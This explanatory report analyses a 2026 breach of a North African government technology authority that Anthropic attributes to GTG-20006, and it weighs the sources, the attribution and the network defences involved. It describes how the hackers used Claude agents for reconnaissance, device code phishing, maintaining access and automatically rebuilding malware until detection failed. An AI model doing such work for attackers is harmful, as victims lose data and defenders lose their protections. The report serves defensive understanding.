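# The use of AI agents in the breach of a North African government technology authority, reported in 2026

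## What was reported, and where the report comes from

A hacking group broke into the network of a government technology authority in North Africa and copied more than 300,000 national identity records, along with commercial registry data on more than half a million companies. The only first-hand account of the intrusion is in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report released on 10 September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The report is about people who used Claude for crime, spying, propaganda and other harmful ends. Anthropic attributes the intrusion to a group it calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The company did not name the authority or the country.

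A month later the breach became an African news story. The coverage began on 13 October with *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), an article Karen Allen wrote for the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a think tank based in Pretoria. On 15 October the news site iAfrica ran a story whose headline credited the finding to the ISS. But the ISS had not investigated the breach. Allen relays what Anthropic published and presents no evidence of her own about the intrusion.

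### The break-in in plain terms

Anthropic describes the break-in in three sentences. The group stole credentials for a VPN appliance, used them to take over the authority's central account server, and then copied the data out.

Credentials, such as a username and password or a digital key or token, prove to a computer system who is logging in. A VPN appliance is a device at the edge of an organisation's network through which staff connect from outside. Anyone with a working login can enter the network as if they were staff. The central account server stores the organisation's user accounts and controls what each user can access, so an intruder who controls it can usually reach much of the rest of the network. Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's network to a place the attacker controls. The originals can stay where they were, which is one reason victims sometimes don't notice.

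An AI agent is a language model that someone has set up to carry out a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, a news story about a different espionage case, similarly says that an agent, unlike a conventional chatbot, can execute commands and run software for its user. For example, if a shop owner has a folder of two hundred scanned receipts, a chatbot can explain how to lay out a spreadsheet of expenses, while an agent can open the files, enter the dates and amounts in a spreadsheet, and email the owner for better copies of any illegible scans. Hackers can set up the same kind of system to examine a target's network or sort stolen files.

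By this definition, Claude by itself is a model, and it becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools and gives it a job. Anthropic says GTG-20006 did this for much of its hacking by building automated workflows around Claude.

### How the account travelled

Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) gives the length of Anthropic's report as 154 pages. The report's cases fall into seven areas, from cyber operations and surveillance to fraud and weapons development. The authority appears in the case study on GTG-20006, most of which concerns Ukraine, European governments and makers of military drones. Anthropic mentions the authority first in a list of targets, as an exception to the usual pattern, and then in the short paragraph about the break-in.

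Anthropic describes the North African breach in one paragraph, with less detail than the incidents around it. For the theft of a drone maker's software, Anthropic describes what the group took, how many days it spent pulling the product apart and what it learned. For the group's hijacking of hotel Wi-Fi, Anthropic also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same technique. It cites no outside report for the North African breach. Anthropic is well placed to know what the group did with Claude because the activity ran through its own models, but that also makes this part hard for anyone else to check. All later reporting on the North African theft is based on Anthropic's paragraph.

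News coverage on the day of publication gave the breach little attention. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) mentioned it in part of one sentence, after the hotel Wi-Fi and a series of WhatsApp account takeovers. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covered the same group's operations against Ukrainian targets but did not mention North Africa.

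Allen picked out the breach because her subject was Africa. She gives it two sentences in an article mostly about surveillance in Mali, fake radio stations in the Central African Republic, invented news in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and batches of ready-made tweets ahead of Kenya's elections. Beyond Anthropic's text, she quotes a company's chief information officer on how far hackers have automated their attacks, and she cites Interpol on AI-linked cybercrime and an African Union agency on the spread of digital government. This additional material concerns cybersecurity in general or the continent as a whole, not what happened at the authority. Her purpose was to argue that African governments should prepare for attacks of this kind.

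Two days later, iAfrica published *ISS: AI Agents Used to Breach North African Government Database* (Whitehead, 2026). The breach, previously a passing mention, is now in the headline, which gives the ISS as the source instead of Anthropic. The ISS was repeating Anthropic's account, which is the only one, but someone who read only this version could easily suppose that an African research institute had uncovered the intrusion and that Anthropic and the ISS had each confirmed it.

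### What changed between the versions

The numbers survived the retelling intact. The descriptions of what happened did not.

| Version | The victim | What happened to the data | What AI did in this breach | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10 September | "a North African government technology authority" | The group managed to "exfiltrate" it | Not specified | GTG-20006, which it links to Midnight Blizzard |
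| CyberScoop, 10 September | "a North African government agency" | The hacker "stole" it | Not specified | A hacker whose actions fit Russian state espionage |
| Institute for Security Studies, 13 October | An "(unnamed) North African government technology authority" | "exposed" | Collected information, did reconnaissance, built infrastructure | Nobody named |
| Whitehead, 15 October | A "Government Database" | "exposing" | "Used to breach" the authority | Nobody in the headline; the story's tag is "Wagner Group" |

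"Exposed" is a weaker word than "exfiltrated". Journalists and security researchers also say data was "exposed" when an organisation leaves a database open on the internet by mistake, even if it is unclear whether anybody took a copy. Anthropic says the group copied the data out, so the people in those records should assume that someone now holds their details.

CyberScoop and Allen also leave out Anthropic's statement that the group took the authority's "full credential database". In Anthropic's sentence, a colon after that phrase introduces the identity records and the company data, as if the credential database contained them. A store of logins would not normally hold a country's company register, so Anthropic may have meant that the group took three separate sets of data. If the group did take the logins as well, the theft was worse than the later accounts suggest.

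The largest change concerns the role of AI. Allen writes that Anthropic found its agents had collected information, carried out "reconnaissance missions" and helped "build the infrastructure" to hack into the authority. Anthropic's paragraph on the authority does not mention AI. Anthropic writes there that the human group conducted the intrusion, stole the credentials and took over the server. Later in the same case study, Anthropic describes how GTG-20006 worked in general. It states that the group used AI "at every point in their operations" and lists reconnaissance and setting up phishing infrastructure among the uses. Allen appears to have applied this general description to the one African victim.

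If the group used AI at every point, it presumably used some in breaching the authority. But Anthropic's general description of the group's methods is a poor guide to the particular steps of this breach. Anthropic says the group got in mainly through a form of phishing aimed at cloud email accounts, and the infrastructure it describes was mostly used for that. At the authority, the group came in through a VPN appliance with a stolen login. Anthropic does not specify whether an agent found the appliance, stole the login, or did nothing until it was time to sort the files.

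Allen also calls the agents Anthropic's own, which is imprecise because Anthropic supplied only the model, and the group built the workflows that used it. Whitehead later reduced the claim to a headline about AI agents breaching a government database, with no mention of human hackers.

The "Wagner Group" tag on the iAfrica story is misleading, because nothing that Anthropic or the ISS published about this breach supports it. Wagner is a Russian mercenary company. Allen mentions it once, in her passage on the Central African Republic, where she cites earlier investigations that found Wagner had hired local people to produce pro-Russian content. She does not connect it with the North African breach, for which she names no culprit. Anthropic judged that the breach was the work of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that, as Reuters notes, the US government has linked to the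 SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

### What is not public

Anthropic has not identified the country or the authority. In its other cyber cases, it also tends to describe victims only in terms such as "an airline" or "an energy company". The figures do not help much in identifying the country or the authority, because they are minimums for what the group took and need not match the size of any national register.

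The report also omits the date of the intrusion. Anthropic gives only a period for its cases as a whole, December 2025 to August 2026, which it describes both as the span of the cyber cases and as the time in which it disrupted the activity in the report. These can differ, because a company may shut down an operation months after the damage is done. The theft probably happened within those nine months, but it could be somewhat older. How long the group stayed inside the network is also unknown.

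No statement by the authority has surfaced in English, French or Arabic news coverage. The authority may prefer not to confirm the theft while nobody has publicly named it as the victim, or its staff may not have recognised their network from a three-sentence account that gives no name or date. The people whose identity records the group took have no public way to find out that they were affected.

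Several smaller gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the case. Anthropic does not explain how the group got the VPN login, where the counts of stolen records come from, or what happened to the data afterwards. It also does not say which Claude model the group used. Across its cyber cases, Anthropic found misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, for which it describes additional safeguards against hacking. It does not break these findings down by victim.

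## The group behind the breach and how it used AI agents

Anthropic blames the breach on a group it calls GTG-20006. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it catches misusing AI. Anthropic appears fairly sure that the group spies for Russia, but less sure which part of the Russian state it works for.

### The evidence that the group is Russian

Besides the group's methods and targets, Anthropic points to one of its operators, who speaks Russian and uses the online handle "JackPoterz".

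The group's use of Russian is weak evidence that it works for the state, since Anthropic's report also covers a Russian-speaking hacker who broke into hotel booking companies and demanded money. The targets are stronger evidence, because GTG-20006 went after Ukrainian officials, military intelligence bodies and companies in the drone industry. Unlike the criminals elsewhere in the report, it did not seek payment data or ransoms.

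The size of the group is unclear. Anthropic mentions "one of the operators", which implies several, but elsewhere describes GTG-20006 as a single espionage operator whose campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". This means that the company considers its evidence compatible with that explanation but does not claim that the evidence rules out others.

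Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) used firmer language about an earlier case, describing the hackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the company made that identification with "high confidence". Anthropic states no confidence level for GTG-20006, so the identification of that group depends heavily on the quality of the public reporting.

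### CaptiveCrunch and the sub-group Storm-2945

The most important public source is Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July. It covers attacks through captive portals, the web pages that hotels and conference centres show guests before letting them online. Since early May, Microsoft had seen hackers tampering with the networks behind these pages so that guests' devices connected to the hackers' own servers. Some guests then saw fake software updates that installed spying tools. Others saw prompts that could give the hackers access to the guests' Microsoft accounts.

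Microsoft named the campaign CaptiveCrunch and attributed it to Storm-2945, which it considers a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear, to the SVR.

GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are probably the same group. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used the method that Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft had not established how the hackers got into the hotel networks, but many of the networks had similar equipment and management systems, and it suspected that the hackers had access to a shared service. Anthropic then reported that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three companies that operate guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which fits that suspicion. The main spying program that Microsoft found posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes a program called CloudSyncSvc.

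Microsoft also says Storm-2945 used AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations, though it does not break that portion down. The most specific evidence it gives is a password-stealing program it calls ChocoShell. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*, comments in the code named particular Microsoft detection signatures and explained each choice made to avoid them. Language models tend to write thorough comments like these, but so do careful programmers, and Microsoft says only that the program's author might have had help from AI.

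Microsoft's and Anthropic's findings are not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation. Anthropic later cites public reporting that agrees with its attribution, but some of the evidence behind that reporting may have come from Anthropic. Microsoft's acknowledgment of OpenAI also raises the possibility that the group used OpenAI's models as well as Claude, though Microsoft does not say so.

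### Which Russian service?

The security firm ReliaQuest was the first company to describe the hotel attacks. Its report, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), compared the methods with those of APT28, which works for Russian military intelligence. Eight days later, Microsoft attributed the attacks to hackers from a different Russian agency, the SVR, and The Record pointed out the difference in *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says*.

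Capraro and colleagues were careful not to attribute the campaign to APT28. They based their comparison on similar methods, which one group can copy from another. They lacked a direct technical link, such as shared servers, reused code or a mistake by one of the hackers.

Google published some evidence of this more direct kind in August. Google's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) covers Storm-2945 under the name UNC7005. In *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*, Paganini (2026) reports that Google followed a trail of internet addresses from the hotel campaign to a fake conference invitation that UNC7005 had used for phishing. Paganini also reports that UNC7005 used an email address nearly identical to one that another suspected branch of APT29 had used a year earlier. According to CyberInsider (2026), Google has high confidence that the group has Russian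 ties and moderate confidence that it is associated with APT29.

| Who made the judgement | Name for the group | Judgement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro and colleagues, 23 July | None | Methods similar to those of APT28 (military intelligence) | No attribution made |
| Microsoft, 31 July | Storm-2945 | Sub-group of Midnight Blizzard (SVR) | None given |
| Google, 20 August | UNC7005 | Russian, associated with APT29 (SVR) | High for Russia, moderate for APT29 |
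| Anthropic, 10 September | GTG-20006 | Consistent with reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard (SVR) | None given |

Google also judged UNC7005 less skilled and less careful than the other suspected APT29 branch. For example, UNC7005 infected some victims with password stealers that anyone can rent from criminals. This is only weak evidence against the attribution, though a foreign intelligence service might be expected to do better. Anthropic argues that AI has made sophistication a poor guide to who is behind an attack, since amateurs can now do work that used to take a well-funded team. By the same argument, the large scale of GTG-20006's operation is not good evidence that a state was behind it.

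The group is very likely Russian and probably belongs to Midnight Blizzard. The evidence is weaker for the North African breach taken alone. Anthropic's attribution depends partly on the choice of targets, and the authority is unlike the group's usual targets. Microsoft does not mention a North African victim. Only Anthropic's statement that "the same actor" was responsible links the breach to this group. The company probably saw the work pass through the same Claude accounts, which would be strong evidence, but it does not explain how it made the connection.

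No Russian response to the accusation about the authority has surfaced. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's findings on the day they were published. Two months earlier, the Kremlin had rejected European accusations of Russian cyberattacks in connection with other incidents. *В Кремле отреагировали на обвинения Европы о якобы причастности РФ к кибератакам* (Миронов, 2026), a Russian-language news story, reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 14 July that Moscow did not accept the claims and that Europe never provided evidence.

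### Whom the group usually targets

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 targeted. The count includes organisations that appeared in the group's plans or scouting, whether or not the group broke into them, so CyberScoop slightly overstated the result when it wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20. The targets included government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with some in the Middle East and Asia. The group also pursued individuals connected to US foreign policy.

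Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats appeared most often among the group's targets. The group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It hijacked WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, with at least two former senior Ukrainian officials among the targets. It also found flaws in camera-streaming services that let it watch victims' live video.

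The group's other recurring interest was the drone industry. GTG-20006 copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, the code and tools engineers use to build products around that system. The group pursued the same interests in its hotel campaign, looking for guests with connections to Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers.

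All this fits Microsoft's description of Midnight Blizzard as consistent in its targeting and focused on intelligence for Russian foreign policy. Anthropic lists two exceptions to the pattern, the North African authority and a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping and ship tracking. The shipping body would at least interest a state that wants to know where vessels are.

### Why the authority might have been a target

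Anthropic does not explain why the group broke into the authority, so any motive is an inference.

The group may have wanted the data itself, an explanation that fits what it took. A foreign intelligence service can use identity records to check people's identities, and a company register to find out which businesses operate in a country. The data would be useful even if the service had no operation under way there.

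The authority could also have been a way to reach other targets. Bodies that provide technology to a government often run systems for its ministries, and Microsoft lists IT service providers among Midnight Blizzard's main targets. GTG-20006 took a similar indirect route when it compromised hotel Wi-Fi companies to spy on hotel guests. However, Anthropic does not report that the group moved from the authority into any other organisation.

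In a separate case, Anthropic connects a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary network, which Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) is believed to have taken over in late 2023. If GTG-20006 works for the SVR, others in the same agency also have an interest in African politics. But the Central African Republic is not in North Africa, and Anthropic draws no connection between the two cases.

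The group may have attacked this government simply because it had the opportunity. It collected credentials in many of its operations, and a working login to a government network is tempting even without a prior plan to attack. Anthropic argues that AI makes such marginal targets more attractive because each one takes less human labour. If an attack that once took two weeks of a skilled hacker's time now takes two afternoons, a low-priority country becomes worth trying.

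Bulk collection of useful data seems the best explanation for the breach, and the group may have taken data from this country because it happened to find a way in. Conceivably, an operator was stealing records to sell on the side, but Anthropic reports no sale or demand for money.

### What the agents did and what people did

The automated workflows Anthropic describes ranged from writing malware and obtaining servers to copying out data. Some used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write software and run commands on a computer. The group wrote "skills" for it, which are sets of instructions that an agent follows whenever a certain kind of job comes up.

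For reconnaissance, the group used AI to identify organisations' email and remote-access systems from the outside. It also used AI to gather information from public sources, which produced lists of people and organisations to target with phishing messages. People in the group still decided whom to attack.

The phishing needed a lot of preparation, and agents did most of it. They researched and registered web addresses, set up email servers, sent the emails, and monitored the results for victims. The people stepped in mainly to revise the skills when a workflow needed improvement.

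The group's main technique was device code phishing. Microsoft lets users approve a device that cannot show a normal sign-in page by typing a short code into a web page on another device. In the attack, the victim types the code into the genuine Microsoft page but unknowingly approves a session that the hackers started, so checking that the page is real gives no protection. The group built a platform around this method and used it to take email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation.

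In May 2026 the group set up a fake registration page for GLOBSEC, a security conference, that asked guests to choose a wine for a fictitious dinner. Paganini reports that the form still contained a reference to "Embassy security policy", left over from an earlier version. Google flagged the page quickly, and the group had a revised one ready within days. Anthropic says the group's system for managing this kind of phishing was called "Embassy Kit", so the leftover line may have come from there. Public sources do not establish whether an agent or a person made the mistake.

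Once the group had access to a network, it used AI to run commands on victims' systems, collect more credentials and move from one machine to another. Anthropic says that AI carried out "portions of the intrusions" under the group's direction. The Insider's otherwise clear summary, *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026), leaves out both qualifications and says that the agents executed commands and stole credentials. A reader could take this to mean that the agents broke into networks by themselves. Anthropic's description is closer to a person choosing the victim and directing an agent that runs the commands and deals with the output.

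The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of mailboxes and chat logs, more than a few people could read, and Anthropic says the group used AI to extract and organise the material. The most detailed example of analysis is the drone vision system. Over several days, the group worked out how the product fitted together, which hardware it contained and which suppliers it depended on, and found details of a product that the company had not announced. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hackers used Claude for this. Anthropic mentions only the hackers when describing this work, though it is hard to see how Anthropic would know so much about it if Claude had played no part.

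Maintaining access involved the least human work. The group automatically registered its own devices with victims' cloud services, which then treated those devices as the victims' own. Capraro and colleagues note that this kind of access survives a password reset. The group also set up scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens (data that keeps a user logged in) and copy files from victims' cloud storage. Anthropic says these jobs ran with no human involvement.

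The human role varied with the task. People chose the victims, wrote and corrected the instructions, and reviewed the results. Agents did the repetitive work in between, some of which required no one at the keyboard. Anthropic distinguishes autonomy from harm, noting that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step.

### Does rebuilding malware automatically shift the cost to defenders?

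Anthropic's broadest claim about GTG-20006 is that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Antivirus products have traditionally relied on signatures, which are fixed features that identify a known piece of malware, such as a distinctive stretch of code. Once defenders circulate a signature, the malware stops working against everybody who has that signature, and the attackers have to spend time and money on a replacement. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modified the malware until it was no longer detected.

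For example, suppose defenders notice each new version of a spying program immediately and need 8 hours to write, test and distribute a signature. The attackers' programmer then needs 40 hours to produce a version that gets past it. The program works for 8 of every 48 hours, or 17% of the time. If an agent can produce the new version in 1 hour, the program works for 8 of every 9 hours, or 89% of the time. Each signature takes the defenders as much work as before but protects them for 1 hour instead of 40.

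The defenders can use AI too. If they also cut their time to 1 hour, the program works half the time. The attackers are still better off than at the start, but much less so than if they alone had automated. In practice, defenders usually need time to discover a new version before they can write anything, which helps the attackers in all of these cases.

Some public evidence supports the claim. Microsoft saw Storm-2945 "rapidly iterating" on its main spying program. But Anthropic does not publish the figures needed to test the claim, such as how many times the agents rebuilt a program, how long each attempt took, or how many victims the group reached only because of the rebuilding. Anthropic says the agents "were designed to" continue until the malware was undetected, but not how often they succeeded. It also qualifies its conclusion, saying that capable attackers can now outpace traditional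 detections "at least in theory" and that the threat is to defenders who rely on "static detections alone".

Many defenders also use behaviour-based detection, which looks for what a program does. Malware that steals saved passwords, for example, has to get at the place where the browser keeps them. Microsoft's report lists detections of this sort for the hotel campaign, including alerts for suspicious access to browser passwords, tampering with antivirus scanning and unusual device code sign-ins. Attackers can't avoid these by changing the appearance of the code. They have to find a different way of doing the job, which may be slow or impossible.

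Behaviour-based detection can fail too. ChocoShell included a measure to get round one of Microsoft's behavioural detections, so the group was already working on how to evade such detection, perhaps with AI. An agent that can redesign how a program operates would be a more serious threat than one that can only disguise it. The public accounts do not show that GTG-20006 had agents that could do this reliably.

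Anthropic reports that some of the group's malware blocked new security updates on victims' computers, so that signatures released later would not reach them. This suggests that signatures still caused the group trouble, because attackers who could always rebuild their malware faster than defenders could respond would have little need to block updates.

The argument also applies only to attacks that use malware. Hackers can use device code phishing to get into an email account without installing anything on the victim's computer. Anthropic mentions no malware at the North African authority, and a better signature would not have stopped someone from logging in with stolen but valid credentials.

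## From a stolen login to the authority's data

The group got into a VPN appliance first, then the central account server, and then whichever system held the authority's records. Anthropic reports what the group did in each system but not which defences it met. A stronger defence in any of them might have kept the data safe.

### The VPN appliance

A VPN appliance checks who is connecting to the office network and encrypts the traffic between that network and a remote worker's computer. An intruder with a stolen login passes the check, and the encryption then protects the intruder's traffic too. The group's connection would have looked to the authority's staff like a colleague working from home, unless somebody noticed that it came at an odd hour or from a foreign location.

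Anthropic's phrase "credentials to a VPN appliance" could mean an ordinary user's login, which would have given the group that user's access to the network. It could also mean an administrator's login to the device itself, which would have been more serious because an administrator can change who may connect, and many of these devices can record the traffic passing through them. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of a year's investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) warns that intruders can use the recording feature to collect unencrypted passwords. He adds that VPN devices typically lack the monitoring software that organisations run on laptops and servers.

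Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists password-stealing malware, publicly exposed databases and program code, and criminal forums among the sources of leaked logins. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes brokers who package stolen logins and sell them to ransomware gangs, which then don't have to break in themselves. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), VPN access accounts for 12.8% of the advertisements on underground forums, second only to remote desktop access. GTG-20006 had its own password stealer, so it may not have needed to buy anything.

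The standard defence is multi-factor login, which asks for something besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone, so a leaked password is not enough to log in. But a hacker can build a fake login page that captures both the password and the code and passes them to the real page within seconds. Phishing-resistant login prevents this with a cryptographic key stored on a small hardware token or the user's own device. The key works only with the real site's address, so the fake page receives nothing the hacker can use to log in.

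This would probably have stopped the group if it had only a password. It would have helped less if the group had stolen an open session, since the login check happens only at the start. Kutscher describes attackers who collect the cookies and tokens that keep people logged in. No kind of login protects against a flaw in the appliance's software that lets an attacker skip the login.

A campaign from early 2026 shows the damage that a missing second factor can allow. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026), Amazon's researchers found that a Russian-speaking hacker had compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. FortiGate devices are firewalls that many organisations also use as VPN appliances. The hacker got in through management pages open to the internet and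 weak passwords with no second factor, without exploiting any software flaw. AI tools then helped the hacker break into account servers and steal password databases. The breach of the authority followed much the same order, but Anthropic does not connect that campaign with GTG-20006.

### Why the account server matters most

When an employee opens a file on a shared drive, the computer that holds the file usually has no password list of its own. It relies on the central account server to confirm who the employee is and which groups they belong to. Employees therefore don't need a separate password for each system, but the other systems accept whatever the account server reports.

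An intruder who controls the account server therefore has little need to break into anything else. The intruder can reset any employee's password, add an account to the group that manages a registry, or create an account for a fictitious employee. The registry then lets the intruder in like any authorised user, and its logs record the name on the account.

Anthropic does not name the product the authority used. The most common one is Microsoft's Active Directory. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies, from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warn in joint guidance that control of Active Directory gives an intruder privileged access to every system and user it manages, including email, file servers and critical business applications. That access can often extend to cloud services. Active Directory is also hard to defend, partly because every user has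 enough permission to look for weaknesses in it, so even a junior employee's login can be useful to an intruder.

Getting the intruder out is difficult. The agencies say intruders can keep their access with methods that bypass multi-factor login and survive the usual clean-up. In the worst cases, the victim has to reset every user's password or rebuild the directory from scratch. Mandiant describes ransomware gangs that created administrator accounts exempt from multi-factor login and password changes. Other gangs copied the whole Active Directory database, which holds every user's password in scrambled form.

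That last practice may explain what Anthropic meant by the authority's "full credential database", since an intruder would find one on a central account server. If the group did copy the database, removing the intruders from the network would not have been enough, because they could have returned with any login that still worked.

Taking over the account server can also weaken the defences that come after it. Suppose the login check, the protection around the account server and the export limit on the registry each stop 7 out of 10 intruders who reach them. If all three work independently, 27 of every 1,000 intruders get the data. Now suppose the account server supplies the registry's list of users exempt from the limit. Intruders who have taken over the server can add themselves to the list, so the limit stops none of them, and 90 of every 1,000 get the data.

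### Keeping administrator accounts apart

The main protection for an account server is to separate administrator accounts into tiers. The top tier holds the account server, the backup servers and the few accounts that can control them. Ordinary servers and staff computers belong to lower tiers. Under the agencies' rule, lower tiers may use a higher tier's services, as everybody does when logging in, but may never control that tier.

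When an administrator logs in to a computer, that computer may keep traces of the login, which an intruder who controls the computer can collect. So an administrator who uses a top-tier account to fix an ordinary server can leave credentials that give access to the whole organisation on one of its least protected machines. The agencies therefore say that top-tier accounts must not expose their credentials to lower-tier systems. They also recommend phishing-resistant login for these accounts and separate workstations for the people who use them.

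Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends the same kind of workstation and adds that administrator rights should expire. If an administrator receives full rights for an hour at a time, a login stolen the next day is much less useful to an attacker.

According to the agencies, such tiers make many attacks on Active Directory much harder and some impossible. Intruders then have to use riskier methods, which defenders are more likely to notice. The tiers are inconvenient, because an administrator may need several accounts and a second computer, and small IT departments often make exceptions.

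Karim, a hypothetical contractor, maintains the appointment-booking system for a government office. He connects from home through a VPN, and his account lets him manage one booking server. Malware on his home computer steals his password, and a spy obtains it.

In a poorly separated network, the VPN requires only the password, and the spy can then reach every server in the building, including Karim's. Six months ago, the head of IT fixed a fault on the booking server using the account that runs the whole network, and the login is still stored on that server. The spy uses it to enter the account server, then adds Karim's account to the group that manages the identity registry. By evening, the spy is copying records. The logs show a contractor at work, an administrator changing a group and a registry manager running an export, and each entry looks normal on its own.

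In a well-separated network, the VPN also requires Karim's hardware key. The spy might get past this by taking over Karim's computer while he is connected, but the connection reaches only the booking server. The head of IT has never logged in there, because the rules forbid it. Somebody else manages that server with an account that works on ten similar machines, so the spy might get all ten. None of them holds the registry, and the account server accepts administrators only from two dedicated computers. Trying to manage it from a booking server sets off an alarm that is easy to interpret, since nobody has a good reason to do that.

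Karim's login was the same in both networks, but it led to the registry in only one of them, because of an old repair job unrelated to him.

Anthropic's short account is weak evidence that the authority's network was closer to the poorly separated one. Anthropic writes that the group stole the VPN credentials and "used them" to take over the account server. Taken literally, this means one set of credentials was enough for both the VPN and the server, which should not happen in a network with proper tiers. But the account may leave out several steps in between.

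### Copying the records out

People usually use a government registry to look up one record at a time, as when a clerk checks a citizen or a bank checks a company. Few ever need the entire register at once, and most of those who do are running backups or moving the data to a new system. Bulk copying is therefore fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary use if someone tracks how many records users retrieve.

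A clerk who looks up 60 people a day would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years, to get through 300,000 records. A limit of 500 records a day per account would not affect the clerk, but an intruder with one account would need 600 days to get through them all. An intruder who controls the account server could use 600 accounts and finish in a day, so the registry also needs a limit on the total across all users. Whoever can raise that limit should have a login that does not depend on the account server.

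The alarm should count records, because even a large number of them can amount to little data. If each identity or company record is 2 kilobytes of text, the minimum number Anthropic reports would total about 1.6 gigabytes, roughly the size of a downloaded film. An alarm on unusually heavy internet traffic could easily miss that. Kutscher recommends alerts for unusual bulk operations and for unauthorised access to devices at the edge of the network.

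Intruders can also bypass the registry's software and copy the files that store its data. Mandiant investigated ransomware cases in which attackers compressed and copied the virtual disks of entire backup servers. They did this from the host machine that runs the virtual servers, where the data-loss controls running inside those servers could not detect it. An export limit in the registry's software would not detect this kind of theft either.

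Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, lists encryption of stored records among the basic ways to reduce risk. An intruder who copies an encrypted disk or backup file without the key can't read it. But many organisations encrypt only the disk, and a running system decrypts its contents for any user with permission to read them. An intruder logged in as the registry's manager therefore receives readable records.

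A safer design keeps the most sensitive fields encrypted inside the database and stores the key in a separate system, which decrypts a few records at a time. An intruder who took over the account server would then not automatically get the key. The authority may have used encryption, and Anthropic does not say whether the records were readable. However, it describes them as identity records and registry data, which suggests that somebody could read them.

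### How often intrusions begin with a stolen login

Two large annual reports suggest that stolen logins have become a less common way in. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 13% of breaches began with credential abuse and 31% with exploited software flaws. These figures cover 19,905 breaches with a known starting point, excluding staff errors and insider misuse. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Help Net Security notes that this is the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen credentials have not ranked first.

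Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. Among cases where it could identify how the attackers got in, it traced 32% to exploited flaws and 9% to stolen credentials, down from 16% the year before. Rapid7, another security firm, found almost the opposite pattern in the incidents it handled that year.

| Sample | Began with a stolen or misused login | Began with an exploited flaw |
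|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all sectors | 13% | 31% |
| Verizon, public administration | 8% | 40% |
| Verizon, Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6% | 47% |
| Mandiant, worldwide | 9% | 32% |
| Rapid7, its own cases | 43.9% (valid account without multi-factor login) | 24.6% |

The firms have different clients and sort cases differently. Mandiant's category for stolen credentials typically covers cases where the first sign of an intrusion is a login with a valid account. A case can instead count as phishing if investigators find that an employee entered the password on a fake page, or as an exploit if they find that the attacker took it through a flaw in the VPN device. The break-in at the authority could fall into any of these categories, depending on facts that Anthropic has not published.

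Verizon's share for credential abuse is well below its overall figure in both the authority's sector, public administration, and its region, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mandiant puts exploits at 51% in the same region, and stolen credentials are not among its top three there. But a region this large is only a rough guide to North Africa, and Verizon cautions that its view of any region depends on local disclosure laws and where its contributors do business.

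None of these percentages covers VPN appliances alone. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, not in VPN products. But Kutscher says that some espionage groups deliberately target VPNs and routers, so the overall ranking may understate the danger to a government body of interest to spies.

Stolen logins play a part in more breaches than the figures for initial access suggest. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password-management software and so has an interest in the subject. Intruders who enter through a software flaw still tend to need somebody's login to go further. The breach at the authority would count towards the 39% however it began, because the group used stolen credentials to reach the account server.

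### What the account leaves out

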